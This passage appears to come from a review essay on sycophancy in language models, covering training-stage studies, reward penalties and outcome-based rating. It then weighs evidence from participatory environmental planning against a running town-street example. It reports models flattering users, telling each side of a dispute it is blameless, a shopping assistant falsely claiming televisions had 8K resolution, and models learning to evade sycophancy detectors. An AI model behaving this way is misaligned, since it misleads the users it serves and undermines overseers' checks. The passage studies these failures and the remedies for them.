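Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of test and model family, by an average of 4.2 points. It lowered sycophancy in four others and left one unchanged. The largest rise was in protecting the user's self-image, and it came from the example answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training material probably matter more than raters' preferences.

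Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that different kinds of sycophancy emerge at different stages of training. Before any assistant training, models already shifted toward an answer someone suggested in the question, and shifted further if that person was a professor. But they largely kept their own answers when a user merely objected. Every later version of each model gave way to such objections more often, including versions trained only on example answers.

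These results are compatible with the amplification formula, which takes the model's starting behavior as given. If training on example answers has already brought agreement to 90%, a one-point bonus at β = 1 can raise it only to 96%. The mixed effects of preference training also fit the finding that reward models score agreement higher on some questions and correction higher on others. But the results are evidence that RLHF is not the only cause of sycophancy. Removing approval from the reward would leave a model with whatever sycophancy it had learned earlier.

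Recent commercial models are still sycophantic, though not uniformly. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) gave models profiles drawn from two weeks of real conversations with 38 users. With these profiles, overly agreeable advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change significantly for GPT 5.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models.

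### A flattering description of plan 1

Suppose the town's adviser tells commuters that the pedestrian street will bring "calmer, more predictable journeys" and leaves out the long detour. The commuters rate the plan at 55, above their bar of 50, so they accept it, but it is really worth 20 to them. The residents and shopkeepers like the plan anyway, so every decision-maker agrees to it, and the commuters end up 30 points worse off than they are today.

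They misjudge the plan because their estimate of it came from the adviser. Their bar is not too low, since they know what the current street is worth to them and are right to refuse anything worse.

Switching to a welfare function doesn't help if the town learns the commuters' utility from the same rating.

| Rule | With the true value of 20 | With the rating of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must accept | Plans 2 and 4 | Plans 1, 2 and 4 |
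| Highest sum | Plan 1 | Plan 1 |
| Highest product | Plan 2 | Plan 1 |
| Highest minimum | Plan 2 | Plans 1 and 2 tie |
| Nash bargaining | Plan 2 | Plan 1 |
| Proportional veto core | Plan 2 | Plans 1 and 2 |

According to the ratings, the pedestrian street now Pareto-dominates the shared street. Even rules that protect the worst-off group no longer give a reason to protect the commuters, because the ratings no longer show that they are badly off. A welfare score would avoid this bias only if it were based on something the adviser's wording couldn't change, such as measured travel times.

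The adviser can mislead people without intending to. Suppose one draft in ten happens to omit the detour, and those drafts are predicted to be the most popular. A system that writes 16 drafts and keeps the one with the highest predicted approval, as the Habermas Machine does, would have an 81% chance of picking a misleading one.

### Whether opposed interests are a check

Groups with opposed interests don't always expose flattery aimed at one another. In the street example, the residents and shopkeepers both gain from plan 1, so they have little reason to mention how long the detour is. The commuters are the only group that plan 1 would hurt, and the misleading description is aimed at them. Falsely reassuring the people a plan would hurt can therefore keep its only likely opponents from objecting.

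Private conversations make this worse, since the adviser can give each group a different account. It could tell residents that through traffic will vanish and commuters that they will hardly notice the change. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, some models similarly told each side of a quarrel that it was not at fault. If all three groups read the same description, they could at least see the contradictions.

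Flattering advice can still bring people's choices closer together. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, from investing money to supporting public policies. Participants said which way they leaned, and some then discussed the decision with an AI model. The model gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with no conversation. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the choices to move apart.

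A version of the model made more sycophantic weakened this effect but didn't push people further apart than no advice did. Participants also found that version less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that approval doesn't keep rising as sycophancy increases. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend toward more sycophancy over time.

Their explanation is that users learn something from the arguments and discount the flattery they have come to expect. People who used AI less often moved less toward the other side. These findings are good news for residents and commuters who ask an AI model to help them think. They are less reassuring about the missing detour, because people can discount praise more easily than they can guess a fact the adviser left out.

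Groups might instead send AI agents to argue for them. If the agents are sycophantic, the commuters' agent may drop a sound objection just to reach agreement. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) had models debate questions with known answers and examined cases where the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right. When two copies of Llama 3.3 debated common-sense questions, they failed to agree on the correct answer in 86% of these cases, compared with 49% for three copies.

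The debates went worst when every agent was told to be highly agreeable, and best when agreeable agents faced others told to hold their ground. When a separate judge decided the debate, the judge's agreeableness had little effect on accuracy. A town that uses such agents should therefore worry more about whether any of them will object than about how agreeable the judge is. But the result applies best to factual disputes, such as how long the detour is, because there is no answer key for questions like how much a commuter's time is worth.

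Evidence on negotiation is more limited. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, suggest that training models to be agreeable may make them concede too early, but they did not test whether it does. Two agents always reached a deal when they had to follow a fixed sequence of offers and replies. When three parties tried to divide resources, only 4.2% of trials produced usable results, so this experiment can't show how the street's three groups would fare.

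An adviser can also fail one group more than another. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as lawyers interviewing simulated clients in 461 cases drawn from court records. Models sometimes accepted a client's mistaken account and built a favorable legal analysis on it. They did worse with clients who deferred to them or said little, though these clients most needed guidance. In the street example, an adviser might record a confident shopkeepers' association's claims as facts, while quieter commuters never mention the journeys they would lose.

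### Penalizing agreement

The most direct remedy changes the reward. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty λ whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative. Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over correcting ones. In the 30% example, λ is exactly one point, which cancels the bonus for agreement. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this correction gives the one closest to the ordinary result of RLHF, so it gives up as little as possible of what else the model has learned.

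The penalty returns the model only to 30%. It also requires a detector that can identify both agreement and user error. Agreement is hard to detect when it takes the form of selective emphasis, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty mathematically and did not test it, though they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. In the street example, the town would first have to know that the commuters' hopes for plan 1 were false, and if it knew that, it could simply tell them.

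### Judging after the consequences

Raters who have just heard a recommendation must predict how it will turn out, and the recommendation itself can distort their prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the human rating but collects it after the consequences are known.

In one of their experiments, the researchers trained a shopping assistant. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can learn about the three available products only by asking. The customer's utility is −1 for a purchase that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and between 0 and 1 for a suitable purchase, with the cheapest suitable product scoring 1. When the assistant was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' true utility fell below zero. In one case, the assistant said that two televisions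 had 8K resolution when neither did.

In the alternative version, a second model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the rater saw this outcome before judging. Satisfaction and true utility then rose together. The same contrast appeared when the assistant recommended restaurants and courses. The rater during training was a language model, but people who later tried the assistants also got better results, and were more satisfied, with the one whose rater had seen the simulated outcomes.

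This works even if the simulation is imperfect, as long as the assistant's persuasive claims can't influence the simulation. Its errors can still mislead the rater, but the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

The town could show commuters simulated journey times before they rate plan 1, or close the street for a trial month. After experiencing the detour, they would presumably rate the plan near 20 and reject it. This seems the best remedy for the flattered commuters, since it corrects the estimate that misled them and still lets them decide. It works less well for effects that take years to appear. Commuters may also be most annoyed during a trial month, before they have found other routes.

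### Reviewers with a reason to object

A reviewer can examine the recommendation before people vote. An informed reviewer, such as a traffic engineer, can supply the missing detour. An adversarial reviewer looks for the strongest case against the plan, which is useful when nobody knows in advance what the adviser left out.

The reviewer of the street plan should answer to the group with the most to lose. A general reviewer whom the town rewards for satisfying all three groups would face the same temptation as the adviser. If the reviewer is an AI model, the debate experiments suggest explicitly instructing it to maintain its position. However, a determined critic can make a good plan look bad. Commuters who hear only the case against the shared street might rate it at 45 and reject a plan that would leave them better off.

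### Separating the plan from its wording

A town can also measure how much of the approval comes from the adviser's wording. It could randomly assign half the commuters to see the adviser's text and the other half to see a plain table of journey times. If the average rating is 55 in the first group and 20 in the second, the wording accounts for 35 points.

The way people word a request also affects the answer they get. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research by Dubois and colleagues, who found that models' measured sycophancy changes substantially when users ask a question instead of making an assertion. Commuters who ask "How would plan 1 affect my journey?" may get a more honest answer than those who write "Plan 1 won't affect my journey much." Cheng and colleagues tried rewriting users' requests in the third person, among other remedies, with mixed results.

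The adviser could also assess each plan before it learns who is asking, since user profiles make many models more agreeable. If the town then has someone else write the descriptions to a fixed template, the adviser's reward depends only on which plan it picks. Someone still has to choose what the template covers, and leaving out journey times would hide the detour just as well.

### Rules about honesty

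Explicit rules limit what an adviser may say, even if people would like to hear it. Shapira and colleagues think their results support training on such rules, or on oversight by other models, because this avoids copying human raters' biases.

But rules can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge score answers using written criteria, and picked values that seemed likely to favor agreement, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Training a small model on criteria that emphasized these values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training on criteria that played them down. An adviser with a rule to be supportive may therefore also need a rule for when to correct people.

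An honesty rule also works better as a requirement than as one more term in the score. If the town adds a few points for accuracy, a misleading description can still win by being popular. If the town instead rejects every description that omits a group's main loss, the adviser can choose the clearest or most persuasive of those that remain.

The check has to be thorough. In the 30% example at β = 2, if a filter catches nine in ten sycophantic answers and no honest ones, 24% of the remaining answers are still sycophantic. Yang and colleagues recommend removing sycophancy earlier, from the example answers and other material that a model learns from first. If a model agreed with false beliefs only 1% of the time before approval training, the same one-point bonus and β would raise that to 7%, compared with 76% for the model that started at 30%.

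## What participatory planning shows about plans that people accept

Public authorities were asking people to agree to plans long before AI systems could recommend any, and researchers have studied hundreds of these cases. Their studies offer a rough test of whether plans that people help shape and agree to are also good plans.

*Public Participation IS the Ingenuity We Need*, from the Federation of American Scientists, follows a January 2025 White House memorandum in defining public participation as any process that engages the public in government decision-making. In planning, this ranges from a hearing where officials listen and then decide alone to a negotiation where stakeholders write the plan.

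Supporters of participatory planning argue that it should produce better plans, because local people know things that officials don't. They also argue that people who have helped shape a plan should be more willing to accept it and carry it out. Some critics regard participation as mostly symbolic, a way for societies to appear to be working on problems they don't want to solve.

### Turning case studies into data

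Most of the evidence comes from studies of single cases, which are hard to compare. A research group at Leuphana University Lüneburg in Germany therefore turned several hundred of them into numbers. Newig, Jager and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in participatory environmental governance*, describe how they searched for published accounts of environmental decisions in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They found more than 2,000 cases, judged 639 of them detailed enough to use, and picked 307 at random. (Some of the group's later papers work with 303 or 305.)

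Three trained readers scored each case separately on 259 variables, mostly on a scale from 0 to 4, and didn't have to agree with one another. The researchers averaged the three scores, giving more weight to those the reader was confident in. The variables covered which groups took part, how intensively people communicated and how much power participants had over the decision. Some cases involved hardly any participation, so the researchers could compare the others with them.

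The readers also scored how good each decision was for the environment, from −4 for the worst case to 4 for the best possible decision, with 0 for business as usual. Rose, Newig and Jager (2025), in *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?*, give the example of the River Brent in London, which ran through a concrete channel. A plan to restore a short stretch of it scored 2.6 because it was a clear improvement but covered only part of the river.

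An environmental score leaves out some of a plan's effects on welfare. In the street example, it would credit the pedestrian street (plan 1) with cleaner air but ignore the commuters' detour. Participation also doesn't establish acceptance, because a group can attend every meeting and still object to the result. The database therefore can't directly compare acceptable plans with optimal ones. But it can show whether plans get weaker when stakeholders have more say, as they might if every group bargained away the parts that hurt it.

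### What went with stronger plans

Across all 305 decisions, environmental provisions were stronger on average when participants had more power over the decision, and this was the most stable relationship. More intensive communication was associated with stronger protection of nature, but not of environmental health. Participants' own attitudes to the environment also mattered a great deal.

The goals of the agency in charge could explain some of this. An agency that wants strong protection may write a strict plan and also invite more people to discuss it. The relationships remained when the researchers adjusted for the agency's goals, but they measured those goals from the same case studies as everything else.

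Rose and colleagues then compared problems that last for decades, such as contamination from a badly built nuclear waste repository, with problems that are easier to reverse, such as pollution from a factory whose permit the authorities could withdraw. The table shows how many points a decision gained on the −4 to 4 scale when one factor rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

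| Factor | All decisions | Shorter-term problems | Long-term problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interests represented | 0.19* | 0.28* | 0.06 |
| Economic development interests represented | −0.18* | −0.24* | −0.10 |
| Deliberation | 0.31* | 0.20* | 0.53* |
| Power given to participants | 0.18* | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Agency chose the process for environmental reasons | 0.28* | 0.28* | 0.30* |

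Deliberation here means that participants exchanged reasons and learned from one another, instead of hiding their aims and bargaining. Rose and colleagues conclude that interests determine outcomes on shorter-term issues, while reasoned discussion does so on long-term ones. This slightly overstates the evidence. The 0.53 estimate comes from 120 cases, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, so its difference from 0.20 may be due to chance.

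The result for shorter-term problems still matters to the town, since a later council could reopen a street that this one closes. Plans for those problems were greener when environmental interests took part and less green when developers did. The plan that participants accept therefore depends on who they are. If the town invited residents and shopkeepers but not commuters, it could report full agreement on the pedestrian street even if commuters opposed it.

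### What participants learned

Stakeholders might improve plans by learning from one another. Newig and colleagues tested this with three measures, each on a scale of 0 to 4. The amount of deliberation averaged 1.74, people's gains in knowledge and skills averaged 1.69, and the extent to which the decision included local knowledge or new ideas averaged 1.09, so people learned more than their plans reflected.

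Newig and colleagues found that deliberation and the use of new knowledge were each associated with better environmental decisions when considered without the other factors. Both associations disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how the process ran and how people got on, with the standardized effect of deliberation falling from 0.29 to 0.04. Trust, a cooperative attitude and the power given to participants still predicted better environmental decisions. The researchers had expected learning to help but reported no evidence that it did, though they allowed that it might help later, while people carry out the plan.

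This seems to conflict with the clear effect of deliberation that Rose and colleagues found in almost the same cases, probably because the two analyses adjust for different things. The 2019 analysis adjusted for trust that grew during the process. If good discussion builds trust, and trust makes a strong plan possible, this adjustment hides part of the effect of discussion. The 2025 analysis did not adjust for how cooperative people were. If cooperative people both discuss things well and agree to strong plans, this omission makes discussion look more useful than it is.

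A third analysis of the database, *Pathways to Implementation* (Jager, Newig and colleagues, 2020), gives learning a larger role. It treated participation as working through intermediate steps and found that participation led to stronger decisions partly because stakeholders' views converged and their capacities grew. The data are fairly good evidence that participation and stronger environmental plans go together, but much weaker evidence of why.

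### Better decisions, or decisions people liked better?

Protecting the environment is only one part of a good decision. *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle, 2000) applied broader criteria to 239 American cases, most of them routine planning by environmental agencies. The criteria included whether a decision was more cost-effective than the likely alternative, whether it left some people better off and nobody worse off, and whether participants supplied information or ideas that officials would have lacked.

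Of the 172 cases with enough information, 117 scored high. In one case, a citizens' task force helped plan the cleanup of a nuclear weapons plant at Fernald, Ohio, and the US Department of Energy credited the task force with saving taxpayers more than $2 billion. Processes that sought consensus scored higher on quality than those that did not.

Some of the criteria come close to measuring acceptance itself, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that acceptance and quality go together. One criterion was whether participants or the researchers who wrote up the case thought the decision was better than the alternative. Another was joint gains, which 48 of 70 cases achieved. A process that needs everyone's agreement will nearly always pass that test, because people rarely agree to a loss. New paving (plan 4) would pass it too, since it gives the shopkeepers two points and leaves nobody worse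 off. Cost-effectiveness was the criterion least tied to agreement, but Beierle could score it in only 18 cases, half of which scored high.

The baseline also made high scores easy to get on some criteria. Beierle assumed that any information from the public was better than none, so participants could score high by submitting facts, whatever the agency then did with them.

Critics had worried that stakeholders would trade away scientific quality to reach a deal. In two-thirds of the cases with data, participants had good access to technical expertise, and in only about 15% did they have little expertise of their own. But a well-informed process correlated only weakly with a good outcome (0.22). In some cases, highly trained participants had too little influence to change anything, and in others, people knowingly compromised. Some of the people who wrote a habitat plan for Clark County, Nevada,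 acknowledged that they sometimes fell short of the biological ideal, but thought they had achieved the best result possible.

Both databases depend on what researchers chose to write up. The US National Academies warn that people who favor participation may be more likely to study it, and that reviewers who favor it may be harder on negative findings. They consider comparisons between kinds of process much less vulnerable to this bias than claims about participation as a whole. Beierle looked for a bias toward successful cases and concluded that it had little effect on the main results.

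### When regulators negotiate

Negotiated rulemaking comes closest to making acceptance the formal target. In this process, a US agency brings the affected groups together to agree on the text of a regulation before proposing it. Supporters hoped this would produce rules faster and prevent lawsuits.

In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese compared negotiated rules with ordinary ones from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and found that negotiation saved little or no time and did not reduce lawsuits. Defenders of negotiated rulemaking disputed how Coglianese had counted both the time and the lawsuits. For *Regulatory Negotiation versus Conventional Rule Making* (2000), Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin interviewed participants in both kinds of EPA rulemaking. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied and thought better of the resulting rules.

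These findings are compatible because participants can be pleased with a rule that outsiders challenge in court. A participant may also like most of a rule but still sue over one clause.

It is harder to say whether negotiation weakens rules. Beierle quotes a participant in talks on emissions from wood-burning stoves who thought the rules were more effective and fairer to industry than anything the EPA would have written alone, but a participant's praise is weak evidence. Coglianese's comparison doesn't settle the question either, because it covered speed and conflict, not the quality of the rules. A better test would compare emissions under negotiated rules with emissions under similar rules the agency wrote alone.

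### Agreement inside and outside the room

The EPA's negotiations over cleaner gasoline show that a plan can satisfy the participants and still anger the public. Business, environmental and public-interest groups, many of them old adversaries, agreed on rules to reduce urban smog. *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation* (Beierle and Cayford, 2001) describes the rules as arguably cheaper for the result they achieved than the likely alternative, and as satisfying more interests. But nobody had consulted the drivers who would pay for the new fuel. At a hearing in Milwaukee they were furious, and many thought insiders had rigged the process.

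Beierle and Cayford looked for the same pattern in the 239 American cases. Most of the cases served participants well. Participants learned a lot in 77% of the cases with data, and the process was highly successful at resolving conflict among them in 61%. The cases served the wider public less well. Participants resembled the population they were meant to represent in only about a quarter of cases, and organizers consulted people outside the group in fewer than half.

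About half of the cases were negotiations, mediations or other processes that sought consensus. These did better than hearings and ordinary advisory committees on every measure of success among participants. But their participants were less representative, and they were less likely to consult anyone else. Only 15% of the negotiations and mediations made an effective effort to inform the public. Sometimes the organizers discouraged this because publicity can upset a delicate negotiation, but more often they didn't think it was important.

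Consensus is also easier to reach when the people who disagree are absent. Beierle and Cayford examined 73 consensus-seeking cases that had resolved a conflict. In 36% of them, agreement became possible or easier because the process excluded some groups, dissenters walked out, or the participants set a difficult issue aside.

During a dispute over deer near Rochester, New York, the state conservation agency chose 11 stakeholders to recommend how to control the deer population. They reached a consensus with little input from anyone else, and the state adopted their recommendations. Protesters came to the press conference, opponents obtained a court order that delayed the plan, and someone later left fake pipe bombs at the homes of two households that supported it.

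In the terms of the street example, the 11 were decision-makers and everyone else near Rochester was a stakeholder without a vote. Even a group with a vote may be divided. The commuters value the shared street (plan 2) at 55, but that could be the average of half who value it at 70 and half who value it at 40. Their representative could then honestly accept the plan for the group even though half its members would be worse off than today.

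One difficulty is that a group small enough to talk things through can't include everyone. Tessler and colleagues discuss a general version of this problem, the political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma" that mass participation, careful deliberation and political equality are hard to combine. Elections include everyone equally but involve little deliberation. Structured discussions among selected citizens offer equality and deliberation but are difficult to scale up.

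Beierle and Cayford recommend using more than one process, so that participants in a broader process can review and ideally ratify what a small group has decided. They would rely on a small negotiation alone only if the issue is complex, mostly concerns private interests, and depends on the negotiators themselves to implement the decision. A main street fails at least the last two conditions. In *Democracy in Practice*, their book on the same cases, they still conclude that participation has improved environmental policy.

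### Why agreed plans stall

After the participants and the public accept a plan, someone still has to adopt it, pay for it and build it. The environmental scores in the German database don't measure whether that happened. The readers based the scores on what each decision required and its likely effects, so Rose and colleagues don't know whether anyone solved the problem.

*From Participation to Policy-Making* (Challies, Newig and colleagues) used the same database to follow participants' proposals into binding decisions. In the initial results, the decisions were slightly weaker environmentally than the proposals. The two matched more closely when the organizers had actively drawn on participants' knowledge. Most of the other factors the researchers expected to matter made no significant difference.

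The exception was local opposition to something with wider benefits, often called a NIMBY ("not in my back yard") problem. Politicians were less likely to adopt participants' recommendations in these cases, which isn't always a failure. If the residents and shopkeepers agreed to send all the traffic down the parallel road, a council that refused would be protecting the families on that road, who had no say in the agreement.

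Matt Leighninger works at the National Civic League, a US organization that promotes public engagement. In *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* (2026), he observes that very well-run processes often produce thoughtful recommendations that have no effect, while more modest processes sometimes change policy. The reasons often lie outside the discussion. Officials may not have promised beforehand to vote on the recommendations or respond publicly by a certain date. Too few other residents may have followed the process to put pressure on politicians, who answer to the whole electorate. The final vote may come months or years later, after interest has faded.

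Leighninger favors making deliberation a regular part of government, as Oregon does with its Citizens' Initiative Review. Research on the Oregon panels found that voters who just knew about the panels came to feel differently about their own political influence. Leighninger's argument is a practitioner's reading of past cases, and governments that promise a vote may already intend to act. But the promise has little downside, so the town could commit, before anyone sees a plan, to hold a council vote on whatever the three groups accept.

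How people reach agreement may also matter. *Can participation improve environmental governance?* (Newig, Kochskämper and colleagues, 2017) compared three cases of water planning in Europe. The most effective plan and the best implementation came from a well-facilitated process with two-way dialogue, in which stakeholders also committed to voluntary action. Three cases are too few to show which of these features made the difference. The voluntary commitments may explain it, since they give some of the people who accept a plan a part in carrying it out.

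### Twenty years to agree on a formula

Kidney allocation in the United States is one case in which a long consultation changed a decision rule. According to Tessler and colleagues, the system in the early 2000s took account of time on the waiting list and the years of life a recipient could expect to gain. Both criteria seem reasonable, but people objected that the system might discriminate against older patients, overlook medical urgency and treat demographic groups unfairly.

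Patients, doctors and others then took part in repeated rounds of public consultation. The process took 20 years and produced a new algorithm that weighs ten variables. Medical practitioners and patient groups praised it widely, and the scholar David Robinson judged that it led to better health for more people and a fairer allocation of organs.

The new algorithm combines the two targets. It still scores patients by formula, as a welfare function scores plans, but the people affected had a say in what the formula should count. They could agree on a rule because few of them knew how it would treat them in a particular case years later. They didn't need to agree on each transplant, which would have been impossible because each kidney can go to only one patient.

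However, the delay reduced patients' welfare. For two decades, whether patients received organs depended on rules that the participants wanted to replace. If the new formula improves health, each further year of consultation helped patients overall only if it improved the formula enough to make up for another year under the old one, and praise for the final version doesn't show that it did.

Tessler and colleagues use the case to argue for AI tools that make deliberation faster. The Habermas Machine writes a group statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes, and a full round on one question takes about 15 minutes. But drafting surely took up only a small part of those 20 years. A faster mediator would not get an agency to act on a recommendation, or make ten competing considerations easier to rank.

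### AI planners and simulated residents

In *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a model to lay out a neighborhood's land uses and roads step by step. The model learned by trial and error to raise a score based on measures such as access to services and green space, and its plans scored higher on these measures than those of human experts. This is planning purely for optimality, since residents don't have to agree to the plan.

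In *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to add residents to the planning process. One language-model agent acts as the planner, and thousands of others play residents with different backgrounds. The planner drafts a land-use plan, the simulated residents discuss it, and the planner revises it in response. To keep the discussion manageable, only some residents speak in each round while the rest listen. In tests on two areas of Beijing, this method beat the alternatives on measures of residents' satisfaction and inclusion. It also beat human experts on access to services and on ecology.

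However, the residents whose satisfaction rose were simulated. The experiment shows that the planner can respond to stated needs, but it doesn't show that real residents of those two areas would accept the plans.

Small errors in a simulation can matter a great deal when the target is a threshold. Suppose the simulation estimates how much each real group values each street plan, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows how often everyone would accept a plan in the simulation.

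| Plan | Do all three groups really accept it? | Chance that the simulation says they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pedestrian street | No | 0.1% |
| 2. Shared street with bus lane | Yes | 49% |
| 3. Wider through road | No | 8% |
| 4. New paving only | Yes | 14% |

The pedestrian street almost never passes in the simulation, because it falls 30 points short of the commuters' threshold for accepting a plan. The shared street fails about half the time even though it is acceptable to them, because it exceeds their threshold by only 5 points. Compromises tend to have such narrow margins, so an adviser that relied on simulated votes would often discard the plans that real people could agree on.

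The opposite error becomes likely when the adviser searches widely. Suppose it generates 1,000 variants of the pedestrian street, all really worth 20 to the commuters, and estimates the value of each with a separate error. There is a 74% chance that at least one will appear to meet every group's bar, and the adviser will present that one.

More simulated residents might not help. Thousands of agents that run on the same language model may all underestimate how much a commuter minds an extra ten minutes, and averaging their answers would not correct that mistake. The only way to detect it is to ask some commuters. Democratic AI likewise tested its rule on real people as well as on virtual players. A town could have simulated residents vote on a plan from a few years ago and compare the result with what real residents said at the time. The comparison should include the groups that objected,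 since a simulation can predict the average well and still miss the one group that would block the plan.

Even an accurate simulation would leave out much of what seems to make participation work. Environmental plans were stronger when participants had real power over the decision, which simulated residents don't have. They also can't promise to change how they travel, and they can't demand a vote at a council meeting.

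Simulated residents may be more useful at an earlier stage. Consensus processes often fail because the organizers forgot someone, as the EPA forgot the drivers. A town could simulate residents from every part of the area, ask what they dislike about each plan, and use their objections to decide which real people to invite. If a simulated family on the parallel road complains about diverted traffic, the town can ask a few real households there and doesn't need to trust the simulated family's rating of the plan.

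Other tools show where people disagree instead of predicting that they will agree. On the website Pol.is, participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree or disagree. As Tessler and colleagues note, this works well with many participants but captures little of their reasoning. For the street, it could show that commuters disagree about the bus lane before their representative accepts it for all of them.
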